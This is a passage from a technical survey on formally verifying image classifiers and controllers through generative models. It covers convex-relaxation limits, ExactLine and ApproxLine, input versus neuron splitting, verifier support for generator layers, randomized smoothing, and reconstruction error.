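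The ratio compares labelled axes only with each other, so it can't detect a change that nobody labelled. If the foggy training images contain more headlights, the fog axis may add headlights and still have a ratio near 0. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) describes a similar problem in a face editor, which added traces of makeup and altered a man's identity when asked to give him a fringe. Restricting the edit to fewer latent entries reduced these side effects.

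### Naming the change in words

Current image editors accept written instructions, which might seem to settle what an edit means. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, tested five commercial configurations, including versions of GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1. Each had to alter either the jaw and neck or the nose on synthetic faces. Every request also listed changes to avoid, such as smoother skin. Ilyosbekov measured the average colour change in the target area and in a protected area of the upper face, and computed

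(change in target) / (change in target + change in protected area)

The median score was 0.682, so the protected area typically changed about half as much as the target. FLUX 3 scored 1.000 on the jaw and neck, but only because it returned near-copies of the original. Pasting only the edited target area into the original photograph raised the median to 0.989, but this would not work for fog, which should change nearly every pixel. The study used only 15 faces and one output per condition.

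Unwanted changes are less common in simple drawings. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) includes tasks such as marking the point where two lines cross. Nano Banana Pro made the required change in 53.0% of attempts, and in 48.7% of all attempts it also left the rest of the image intact. About one in twelve of its otherwise successful edits damaged something else.

Road scenes contain many more details that have to stay fixed. According to *HorizonWeaver* (2026), existing editors that follow instructions do not reliably preserve lanes, signs and vehicles. *WeatherCity* (2026) compares several ways of adding weather to city scenes and finds that methods that edit the flat image often warp vehicles or add structures that don't exist when they add snow. Its own method first reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, so haze can thicken with distance while vehicles keep their shape.

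*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces a benchmark for instruction-based edits that lists the attributes an edit should preserve and measures how much a scoring model's confidence in each one changes between the original and the edited image. The same kind of measurement would work for a latent direction. Someone who wants to certify robustness to fog could compare the scoring model's confidence in lanes, signs and vehicles at both ends of the fog axis.

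### Tying latents to physical quantities

Labels for presence and absence give an axis a name but no unit. If a latent variable is a distance in metres or an angle in degrees, an interval on that axis has a physical meaning. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define this for world models, which predict what a system will observe next. Their definition requires a map p from latent vectors to physical states such that

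p(F(z)) = F_phys(p(z)) for every z

Here F is the model's prediction for one time step, and F_phys is what physically happens in that step. Predicting in latent space and then converting to physical quantities must give the same result as converting first and then applying the true physics.

World models don't reliably learn this unaided. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested a similar condition on three leading models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, in three simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. None faithfully reproduced the dynamics, even when the controller trained with it solved the task. Models trained on images were particularly poor at estimating velocities. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) found that the physical variables couldn't all be reliably recovered from the latent vectors of a robot's world model.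 Adding the robot's own sensor readings to the training made those variables recoverable.

Peper and colleagues propose four principles for building physical meaning in:

- Divide the latent space by function, for example into the vehicle's own motion, its relation to other road users, and appearance.
- Specify how each part should respond when the image changes. More brightness should alter the appearance part and leave the physical part alone.
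- Train with every available kind of label, from exact positions to rough intervals.
- Draw separate objects with separate small generators, so that a verifier can analyse them one at a time.

The second principle is the most relevant to fog. If g adds fog to an image x and h is the intended change to its latent vector, training minimises

‖enc(g(x)) − h(enc(x))‖²

where enc is the encoder. Choosing an h that changes only the fog entry penalises the encoder whenever fog affects any other entry.

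In tests on two simulated systems, a cart with a pole and a lunar lander, each of the first three principles improved predictions of the physical state, although the second had less effect on the cart. For the lander, using separate generators cut the number of parameters from 360,773 to 78,101 but raised the average image error from 0.188 to 0.306. Peper and colleagues did not run a verifier on any of these models.

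They argue that verification through a generator with uninterpretable latents gives no guarantee about the physical world. This is too sweeping for a generator like Serrano and colleagues' lane-marker generator, whose inputs are already a distance and an angle. However, there is no proof in that case that the generator's images show the distance it was given. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between a model and the real world remains an open problem even when the latents are interpretable.

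In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) apply several of these principles without exact labels. For each image, the training data contain 50 values drawn from an interval near the true state, as an imprecise position sensor might supply. In one version of their model, a single encoder produces a latent vector with a physical part and a visual part, and training pulls the physical part towards the average of those values. They warn that information can leak between attributes in this design. Their most accurate version trains an encoder for images, then a second one that extracts the physical state. They also supply the form of the equations of motion and let training find constants such as the mass of the pole. The learned constants were close to the true values for the cart and the lander, but the true values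 for a small racing car are unknown.

The physical state contains only the variables in the equations of motion, such as position, speed and angle. The visual part, which has no labels, covers everything else that affects the image, including background movement. Fog doesn't appear in the equations, so it would end up in the visual part, mixed with every other change in appearance. Giving fog its own axis would require a measurement for each training image, such as visibility in metres.

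## Pushing a latent region through the generator and the classifier

A latent region with a clear meaning can still be hard to verify. The region is usually a simple shape, such as a segment or a box, but the generator bends it into a curved set of images. Most verifiers enclose sets of values in convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Even the smallest convex shape around a curved set, its convex hull, includes images that the generator never produces, and a proof fails if the network under test gets any of those wrong.

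### A bent line of images

Consider a generator that turns one latent number a, between 0 and 1, into a two-pixel image:

G(a) = (ReLU(1 − 2a), ReLU(2a − 1))

The classifier's score is 0.25 minus the smaller pixel value, and its answer is correct when the score is positive. As a rises from 0 to 0.5, the first pixel fades from 1 to 0 while the second stays at 0. The second pixel then brightens to 1 as a rises to 1, while the first stays at 0. The smaller value is always 0, so every generated image scores 0.25.

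These images form an L from (1, 0) to the corner at (0, 0) and then to (0, 1). Any convex shape that contains both ends of the L also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). No value of a generates that image, and it scores −0.25, so no verifier can prove the property by enclosing the images in a single convex shape.

Linear bounds, which solved the earlier brightness example, fail here for the same reason. The input to each ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the upper lines are 1 − a for the first pixel and a for the second. The smaller pixel is at most the average of the two, which these lines limit to 0.5, so the lower bound on the score is −0.25. Intervals do even worse because they also allow the image (1, 1), which scores −0.75.

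Splitting the latent segment at a = 0.5 solves the problem. Each ReLU is linear on each half, so the images are (1 − 2a, 0) on the first half and (0, 2a − 1) on the second. Both images are straight segments, which are their own convex hulls, so the bound on each half is exactly 0.25. Any split point between one third and two thirds, not only the one at the corner of the L, gives a positive bound on both sides. With a split at 0.4, for example, the bound on the larger piece is about 0.08, which is enough for a proof.

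The same thing happens with real images. In the turning-head example of Mirman and colleagues, the midpoint in pixel space between a left-facing and a right-facing photograph is a double exposure of the two. Every convex shape that contains both photographs also contains the double exposure.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that this limit applies to every verifier that bounds a ReLU network layer by layer with convex shapes. If you cut the network in two at any layer, the verifier's lower bound can't exceed the lowest score that the second part gives on the convex hull of the first part's outputs. Cutting a composed network at the image shows that the bound can't exceed the classifier's lowest score on the convex hull of the generated images. The limit holds even if the verifier bounds all the neurons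 in a layer together, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

Bounding several layers together can help with a particular network, but for any fixed fraction of the layers less than all of them, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which this approach also fails. Their construction inserts layers that leave their inputs unchanged, so it is weak evidence about any particular generator. They also proved that splitting the input region makes the tightest layer-by-layer bounds exact if each piece stays convex after every layer. The two halves of the L meet this condition.

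### Following a segment exactly

When the latent region is a segment, a program can find all the straight pieces directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, call their method ExactLine. It works for networks whose layers are made of flat pieces, such as ReLU and max-pooling layers. For a ReLU network, the steps are:

1. At a linear layer, compute the new positions of the segment's endpoints. The segment between them stays straight.
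2. At a ReLU layer, find every neuron whose input changes sign along the segment. If the input runs from q to r, it reaches zero a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. Split the segment there.
3. Pass each piece to the next layer and repeat.

In the L-shaped example, the ReLU inputs run from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 1, so both cross zero halfway and the method makes one split. Sotoudeh and Thakur's own example is a small network that takes a person's age and income and returns a loan score and a premium. They follow the line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The ReLU inputs run from −1 to 2 and from 4 to −2, so they cross zero one third and two thirds of the way along. This splits the line into three pieces at ages 23.3 and 26.7.

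On each piece, the difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score is linear, so its lowest value is at an endpoint. Checking a finite list of endpoints therefore shows whether the property holds at every point on the segment.

The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces, which grows at most in proportion to dˡ for a network with l ReLU layers of d neurons each. Yuan and colleagues say that working with latent segments reduces the complexity of complete certification from exponential to polynomial, but this holds only for a fixed number of layers, since that number is the exponent.

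In practice, most neurons never change sign along a given line, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. For three classifiers of small photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the line from a black image to each test image and found an average of about 2,600 to 14,100 pieces. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input.

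The exact method can also find errors that sampling misses. On one line of inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, every sampled input produced the advice "weak left", but ExactLine found a stretch where the output was "strong left".

### ApproxLine and the safe share of a segment

A generator usually bends a segment in many more places than a classifier does, because a detailed, changing image needs many short pieces. Exact propagation can then run out of memory. ApproxLine, by Mirman and colleagues, saves memory by following some pieces exactly and enclosing others in boxes. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version called GenProve.

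ApproxLine splits segments at ReLU layers, as ExactLine does. Before each convolutional layer, it also simplifies every chain of segments that has more than 1,000 endpoints. It replaces each group of short neighbouring segments with a box around them and leaves longer segments unchanged. It then uses interval arithmetic to carry the boxes through the remaining layers. A row of small boxes can follow a curve, so it can leave out the double exposure that a single convex shape would include. The method is the same as ExactLine if it uses no boxes, and it reduces to interval arithmetic if it puts one box around the initial segment.

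Each segment or box also has a weight, the share of the original latent segment it represents. Splitting a segment divides its weight in proportion to length, and merging pieces adds their weights.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a chain that has corners at (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four segments have weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A ReLU layer splits two of them where the first coordinate changes sign, making six segments. ApproxLine then merges the first five into a box with opposite corners at (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) and a weight of 0.6. The last segment, from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), keeps its weight of 0.4.

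Suppose the output is correct wherever the second coordinate is larger than the first. That is true throughout the box and on the first 70% of the remaining segment, so the correct share is exactly 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88.

Suppose instead that the output is correct wherever the second coordinate is above 3. The remaining segment contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Only part of the box satisfies the condition, and ApproxLine no longer records where the five merged segments lie inside it. The box could therefore contribute anything from 0 to 0.6, so the guaranteed range is 0.24 to 0.84. The true share, calculated from all six segments, is 0.64.

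In general, the bounds are

- lower bound = weight of the correct parts of segments + weight of boxes that are correct throughout
- upper bound = weight of the correct parts of segments + weight of boxes that are correct at any point

If every segment and every box is correct throughout, the property holds on the whole latent segment.

In 2020, Mirman and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. The generator, which produced images of 64 by 64 pixels, had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching labels, they bounded the average share of the segment on which the detector's answers stayed the same. Each method could run for up to 60 seconds on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

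- ApproxLine gave bounds less than 0.002 apart on average, in under 30 seconds.
- Exact propagation often ran out of memory.
- Random sampling, with a confidence level of 99.99%, often ran out of time before its interval was as narrow.
- A method based on zonotopes, a type of convex shape that records some of the dependence between values, was the fastest but proved nothing.

They repeated the comparison on handwritten digits with smaller networks, where exact propagation always finished but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Two zonotope methods with greater precision ran without memory problems but proved nothing, which is consistent with the convex-hull argument.

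For one face and its mirror image, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes kept the right answer along the entire segment. For the others, the detector's answer really did change. For another face, to which the generator gradually added a moustache, ApproxLine proved the same for 30 attributes. The detector kept its answer for "no beard" on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. These results show that the proofs were feasible at this size, but each test used only one photograph, so they don't indicate how robust the detector is on other faces.

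### Regions with several dimensions

When the latent region has two or more dimensions, following many segments through it leaves gaps between them. Finding every flat piece of the region would close the gaps, but the number of pieces grows quickly with dimension. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. With 100 such neurons, the boundaries can cut

- a segment into at most 101 pieces
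- a two-dimensional region into at most 5,051
- a five-dimensional region into at most about 79 million

Later layers cut these pieces up further.

Verifiers therefore use branch and bound instead of listing every piece. An input split usually halves the latent box along one dimension, as *Closing the Loop* describes. Inside a small enough box the generator is nearly linear, so the convex hull adds few images that the generator can't produce. The verifier stops splitting a box once the bound there is positive, so boxes can stay large where the margin is wide and shrink where it is narrow. A fixed grid, like the 400 cells that Serrano and colleagues used for their lane-marker network, doesn't adapt to the margin.

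The alternative is to split on a neuron. In the L-shaped example the two kinds of split coincide, because the first neuron is on exactly when a is below 0.5. In higher dimensions, a neuron split follows the neuron's boundary at any angle, while an input split can cut only parallel to the sides of the box. But an input split is easier to choose, since there are only a few dimensions rather than the thousands of neurons in a large network, and it tightens the bounds on many neurons at once.

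Branch and bound can also bound a probability over a latent distribution. If a verifier has linear lower and upper bounds on the score, then

P(lower bound > 0) ≤ P(score > 0) ≤ P(upper bound > 0)

Suppose a is uniformly distributed in the L-shaped example. One of the best lower lines is a − 0.75, which is positive only when a is above 0.75, so it guarantees a probability of at least 0.25, while the true probability is 1. Splitting at a = 0.5 and adding the results for the two halves gives the exact answer.

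Wang and Tsiotras (2025) compared the two kinds of split on problems of this sort in *BaB-prob*. They added a small amount of normally distributed noise to an input and checked whether the network's answer would stay correct with at least 95% probability. Their tool splits on neurons, and an earlier tool, PV, splits the input. The table shows the share of problems each approach decided within two minutes. For their tool, it uses the better of two versions.

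| Benchmark | Number of inputs | Splitting the input | Splitting on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | 2 to 5 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Taxiing aircraft, with an image generator | 4 | 100% | 95.0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 7.0% | 57.0% |

The taxiing problem is the only one with a generator. Its inputs are two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two latent numbers for the surroundings. Input splitting took an average of 0.08 seconds on it, compared with 21.46 seconds for neuron splitting. Input splitting doesn't always do better when there are few inputs, as the control tasks show. Wang and Tsiotras also use sampling to estimate the probabilities in their own tool, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases. Its answers therefore have a small chance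 of error, unlike ApproxLine's bounds.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

### When a latent region is cheaper than a pixel ball

Splitting the latent region rather than the pixel space saves computation mainly because it produces fewer boxes. Halving every side of a box once produces 32 smaller boxes in 5 dimensions, about a billion in 30, and about 10²³⁶ in the 784 dimensions of a small handwritten digit. Input splitting is therefore practical for a generator with five inputs, such as the one in the driving benchmark, but not for a norm ball over all the pixels of its images.

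However, the verifier also has to bound the generator, which contained three quarters of the neurons in the celebrity experiments. The latent region also has to cover a visible change, which can switch many neurons on or off in both networks, whereas a very small pixel ball may leave most of the classifier's neurons fixed on or off. Verifying a latent region is likely to take less computation when the region has only a few dimensions, the generator is small or close to linear, and the margin is wide enough to verify fairly large boxes. Hanspal and Lomuscio name scalability as one of the two main difficulties of verification in latent space, and they use an invertible encoder partly to try to avoid it.

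Generating detailed images usually takes more than a few latent numbers. The generators in the celebrity experiments had 32 or 64, and each of ApproxLine's certificates covered a single line through that space. Halving every side of a 64-dimensional box once would produce about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ boxes.

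## Which generator architectures verifiers can handle

The compute needed for verification depends on the generator's layers as well as the number of latent dimensions. A verifier needs guaranteed bounds for every operation, and some operations have much looser bounds than others.

### Convolutions and normalization

Many generators use transposed convolutions to turn a few numbers into thousands of pixels. A transposed convolution multiplies each input value by a small grid of weights, places the resulting grids at regular intervals on a larger image, and adds the values where they overlap. Each output is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, so a verifier can propagate linear bounds through the layer exactly. In a network of transposed convolutions and ReLUs, it only needs to approximate the ReLUs.

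These layers can still take a lot of computation to verify because they create many neurons from few parameters. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a generator of driving scenes with three such layers. It has only 28,591 parameters, since a convolution reuses its weights at every position, but 14,336 ReLU neurons. The last two of these layers have 4,096 and 8,192 neurons, so a verifier that bounds each neuron in terms of the previous layer may need up to 34 million coefficients for a single box of inputs.

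Generators also contain normalization layers, which rescale values to keep training stable. After training, batch normalization subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, so it is linear too. Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation from each input, so the verifier has to bound a division by a quantity that varies with the input.

Suppose a layer normalizes two values, the first fixed at 1 and the second anywhere between 0 and 0.8. The first value's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both equal half the difference between the two values, so the normalized first value is always 1. A verifier that bounds the distance and the standard deviation separately gets a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each, and therefore a range of 0.2 to 5 for their ratio.

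Akinwande and colleagues chose batch normalization because verifiers bound this division loosely. Ladner and colleagues report that the vision transformers in one of the competition's benchmarks also use batch normalization instead of the usual layer normalization.

### Distilling a GAN into a small ReLU network

In 2021 most verifiers accepted only fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got around this by training a second generator to imitate the first. Their images show a runway from a camera on an aircraft's wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They first trained a convolutional GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's state s, which consists of its sideways position and heading, and a latent vector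 z with two entries. They then trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons by minimising the average of

‖G_conv(z, s) − G_small(z, s)‖₁ − λD(G_small(z, s), s)

over random states and latent vectors. The first term makes the small network copy the GAN's images. D is the discriminator's estimate of how likely an image is to be real, so the second term favours realistic copies. They set λ to 0.007.

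Katz and colleagues also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, without GAN images to copy. It suffered from mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images, and seemed to produce only views between the painted dashes of the centre line.

The proof is valid even if the small network copies the GAN imperfectly, because the verifier analyses the small network and certifies results for the images it generates. Copying errors matter only if they make the images less like real ones, and here they seem not to have. On held-out frames, Akinwande and colleagues measured a root mean square pixel error of 0.0407 for the distilled network, which has 232,000 parameters, and 0.0414 for a retrained convolutional GAN with 2.76 million. The comparison slightly favours the distilled network, since the GAN it copied had seen the held-out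 frames in training.

Several current tools accept convolutions directly, so distillation is now useful mainly for making a generator smaller.

### Refining sigmoid outputs

Most image generators end with a sigmoid or tanh function, which keeps pixel values within a fixed range. Both functions are curved everywhere, so a verifier can't make them linear by fixing a neuron as on or off, as it can with a ReLU.

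For inputs between −2 and 2, a standard enclosure of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) uses two parallel lines with a slope of 0.105, one through each end of the curve. At x = 0, the lines allow any output from 0.33 to 0.67, although the sigmoid gives 0.5. A generator of small colour photographs has 3,072 sigmoids, one for each colour value. Slight errors in these values can combine to give an image that the classifier gets wrong but that no latent vector produces.

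Wu and colleagues remove these false counterexamples with a technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines.
2. Run a verifier on this approximate network. If it proves the property, the property also holds for the real network, whose behaviour lies within the approximation.
3. If it finds a counterexample, compare each sigmoid's output with its input. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
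4. Otherwise, choose some of the sigmoids that don't match, give each a tighter bound that excludes the wrong value, and return to step 2.

The tighter bound is a line with one bend, which meets the curve at the counterexample's input. Suppose the verifier used an output of 0.4 at x = 0, which is too low. The new lower bound is

- 0.5 + 0.25x for x ≤ 0, the tangent at 0, which lies below the curve because the curve bends upwards there
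- 0.5 + 0.19x for x > 0, the chord from x = 0 to x = 2, which lies below the curve because the curve bends downwards there

This excludes the output of 0.4 and tightens the bound at nearby inputs. At x = 1, the lowest permitted output rises from 0.43 to 0.69, closer to the true value of 0.73.

Every bend gives the verifier another case to consider, so Wu and colleagues add at most 30 in the first round and double the limit in each later round. Bending the bounds of all the sigmoids at the start worked less well, certifying an average latent radius of 0.137 for one pair of digit networks, compared with 0.157 for gradual refinement. Wu and colleagues prove that each round excludes the current false counterexample without excluding any real behaviour, but not that the process always ends.

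Refinement brought modest gains over ordinary branch and bound. For each of 100 images, Wu and colleagues increased the latent radius δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or ran for 20 minutes. Depending on the networks, refinement raised the average certified radius by about 5% to 13% and made the average running time 2 to 18 times as long. All the generators had a single hidden layer.

They then tested normally trained classifiers against seven kinds of change, using both digits and photographs for three of them. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify at each radius.

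| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST digits | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST digits | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST digits | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
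| CIFAR-10 photographs | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

δ isn't comparable between generators, so the rows can't be used to rank the changes by difficulty. The regions are also small. In the 8-dimensional latent space, only about 1 in 100,000 vectors drawn from the model's distribution lies within 0.5 of the centre.

The share of images that could be certified depended heavily on how the classifier was trained. For sheared digits at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62.4% of images for an ordinary classifier and 86.6% for one trained for the expected change. Two other training methods gave almost the same accuracy on sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified rates of 37.0% and 73.8%. Accuracy on generated images is therefore a poor guide to how many of them a verifier can certify.

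Sigmoid outputs are now much less of an obstacle. α,β-CROWN can branch on general nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs. It is also one of several tools that can bound tanh, a stretched and shifted sigmoid.

### Products of two varying quantities

Some generators multiply one varying quantity by another. In Akinwande and colleagues' driving generator, the latent is the sun's altitude, and it changes the brightness and colour of the scene by rescaling and shifting whole channels of the image:

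(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

Here h depends on the state, and γ and β are linear functions of the latent z. Neither a linear layer nor a ReLU computes a product like γ(z)·h, so the verifier encloses it between flat planes. If x lies between a and b and y lies between c and d, then (x − a)(y − c) can't be negative, which gives

xy ≥ ay + cx − ac

The other three pairs of limits give another lower bound and two upper bounds. The four bounds together form the McCormick relaxation, whose largest error on either side is (b − a)(d − c)/4. For example, if both quantities range from 0 to 1 and both equal 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 0.5. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter of its size, so splitting the input tightens the relaxation quickly.

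Akinwande and colleagues use this operation only twice, on the last set of features and on the image just before the tanh, so the error passes through very little of the generator. A generator can also avoid the products by taking the latent vector as an extra input alongside the state, as Katz and colleagues' GAN does.

### Attention

Attention combines several of these difficulties. The layer splits an image into patches and computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each patch. The output for patch i is a weighted average of the values, with weights

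wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

To bound the output of self-attention, a verifier has to handle a product of two varying vectors, an exponential, a division, and then a product of the resulting attention weights and the values. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of patches, from 256 for 16 patches to 65,536 for 256 patches.

Akinwande and colleagues measured how attention affects verification using three perception heads, networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. The heads belong to the system under test, not the generator, but attention is just as hard to bound in either place. The researchers paired each head with the same generator and started verification on the same 100 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds. A cell counts as verified if the car provably stops in time from every state in it.

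| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | GPU-hours | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 9.75 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, similar size | 112,000 | 55 | 9.91 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, full size | 1.73 million | 10 | 9.67 | 0.166 m |

Verification of the convolutional head finished the 100 cells and continued to others. It took about 5 minutes per verified cell, compared with 11 minutes for the small attention head and nearly an hour for the large one. Attention did not improve accuracy at equal size. The large attention head was more than twice as accurate, however, so a developer who chooses the convolutional head to get a proof gives up accuracy.

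Attention in the generator caused a worse problem. Akinwande and colleagues found that an H100 graphics card did not have enough memory for verification with an earlier GAN, which uses attention, has 3.86 million parameters and generates colour images of the same driving task. Their own convolutional generator reproduced held-out simulator frames better. Its structural similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the GAN. Part of the gap may have arisen because their generator received the sun's altitude for each frame and the GAN had no such input.

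### Flows and diffusion models

How hard a normalizing flow is to bound depends on the form of its invertible layers. A common type, the coupling layer, splits its input into halves x₁ and x₂, leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with

y₂ = x₂·exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

where s and t are ordinary networks. Inverting the layer only requires subtracting t(x₁) and dividing by the exponential. The verifier has to bound that exponential and a product. If s is a constant, both difficulties disappear, and a flow built with ReLU networks for t is piecewise linear. A constant s also makes the layer stretch volume by the same factor everywhere, which is what Abu Zaid and colleagues require for latent regions of known probability.

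A flow model's latent vector has as many entries as the image has pixel values, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour photograph. Splitting the input region is therefore impractical unless the region varies in only a few latent directions.

Diffusion models are harder because they apply a network repeatedly. In a sampler that adds no fresh noise, one step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ − bₜε(xₜ, t)

where ε is the denoising network and aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers. For a verifier, 50 steps amount to a network with 50 copies of ε in a row. Each copy often contains attention and group normalization, which divides by a varying standard deviation as layer normalization does. Suppose each step made the bounds 20% wider than necessary and these factors multiplied. After 50 steps the bounds would be about 9,000 times too wide, but after 4 steps only about twice too wide. The starting noise also has as many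 entries as the output, and samplers that add noise at every step have more still.

Distillation could help here, as it did for GANs. A small network trained to copy a diffusion model's images in one pass would avoid the repeated steps, and the certificate would cover the small network's images.

### Generators in the verification competition

The competition's generator benchmarks (driving, taxiing and sheared digits) all use models that produce an image in one pass. All three were already in the 2025 contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools competed that year and thirteen in 2026.

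In 2026 the average time limit per problem was 5 minutes for sheared digits, 15 for taxiing and 17 for driving. Several tools settled every digit and taxiing problem, so those two benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading tools. The digit networks have at most 855,000 parameters. Only 8 of their 792 inputs vary, and the other 784 are the pixels of a fixed image.

The layers a tool supports still limit which benchmarks it can enter. Ladner and colleagues list Bright, which handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, as an entrant for taxiing but not for driving or sheared digits. The ReLU verifier nnenum entered taxiing and driving but not sheared digits, where the generator ends in sigmoids. NNV entered all three. Its latest version, NNV3, adds support for graph neural networks, video, changes to a network's weights and fairness properties.

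Until 2026, the contest's specification format couldn't express a property involving several networks, so benchmark authors had to merge the generator and the network under test into one file. The taxiing benchmark also needed extra connections to copy its inputs to its outputs, because the format couldn't relate the two. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a property to refer to several networks. For example, a user could require two classifiers to agree on every image from the same generator. PyRAT, one of the tools that support such properties, tracks the relations between the networks' values.

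### Statistical certificates for larger generators

When a generator is too large to bound, sampling can provide a weaker guarantee. NNV offers one based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that scales to larger networks, but the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

Randomized smoothing is another option, and it works with any architecture because it only has to run the networks. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed version that works as follows:

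1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to the latent vector z, many times over.
2. Generate an image from each noisy vector and classify it.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p be the probability of that answer, and suppose p is above ½. Moving z by a distance r moves the whole noise distribution by r, which can reduce the answer's probability to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s)

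where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above ½ as long as r is less than sΦ⁻¹(p), so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every latent vector within that radius. The generator can be as complicated as a diffusion model, since the argument depends only on the noise.

In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. If s is 0.5 and all 10,000 samples give the same answer, then p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 1.6. With 1,000 samples, the radius would be about 1.2. Each sample requires one run of the generator and classifier, so 10,000 samples from a 50-step diffusion model require 500,000 runs of its denoising network.

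Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing to certify classifiers on the sets they had learned. Wu and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee is probabilistic, whereas a verifier's is deterministic. In the example, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling.

The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier. The original classifier may still misclassify individual images in the region, so a system that relies on the certificate has to deploy the smoothed one. For each camera image, the system would need to find a suitable latent vector, then generate and classify thousands of variations, which may be too slow for a moving vehicle. The certificate doesn't directly apply to images that the generator can't reproduce, because they have no exact latent vector.

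## Carrying a certificate from the generated image back to the real one

A proof about a latent region around an encoded photograph covers the generator's reconstruction of that photograph, which is a different image. In their experiments on pairs of faces, Mirman and colleagues use the attribute detector's output on the first reconstruction as the reference answer, so the original photograph affects the proof only through its encoding. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that such a proof may not even cover the photographs that define the region.

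### Where the reconstruction error comes from

Reconstruction error is the difference between a real image and the image the generator produces from its encoding. One cause is a lossy encoder, which gives different photographs the same latent vector. If the encoder drops eyeglasses, the generator produces the same image whether or not the person in the photograph wears them. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that a proof may then suggest that glasses don't affect the classifier, although the region the proof covers contains no images that could be used to test this.

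The generator can also produce blurry images. When several sharp images fit the same latent vector, the output with the lowest average squared error is a blend of them.

Finally, the real image may lie outside the generator's range. In *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019) used a GAN trained on celebrity photographs to recover a man's face from incomplete measurements, and the GAN removed his glasses and beard. They attribute such errors to mode collapse, biased training data and a latent space of the wrong size. *Reducing the Representation Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder* (2020) notes that a GAN that produces visually appealing images can still have a large error on a particular photograph.

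### Finding the closest generated image

Inversion by optimization removes the encoder's share of the error. Instead of accepting the encoder's latent vector, a program searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

usually by gradient descent. The search can stop at a poor solution. Asim and colleagues found that their GAN results varied with the random starting point, so they averaged three runs.

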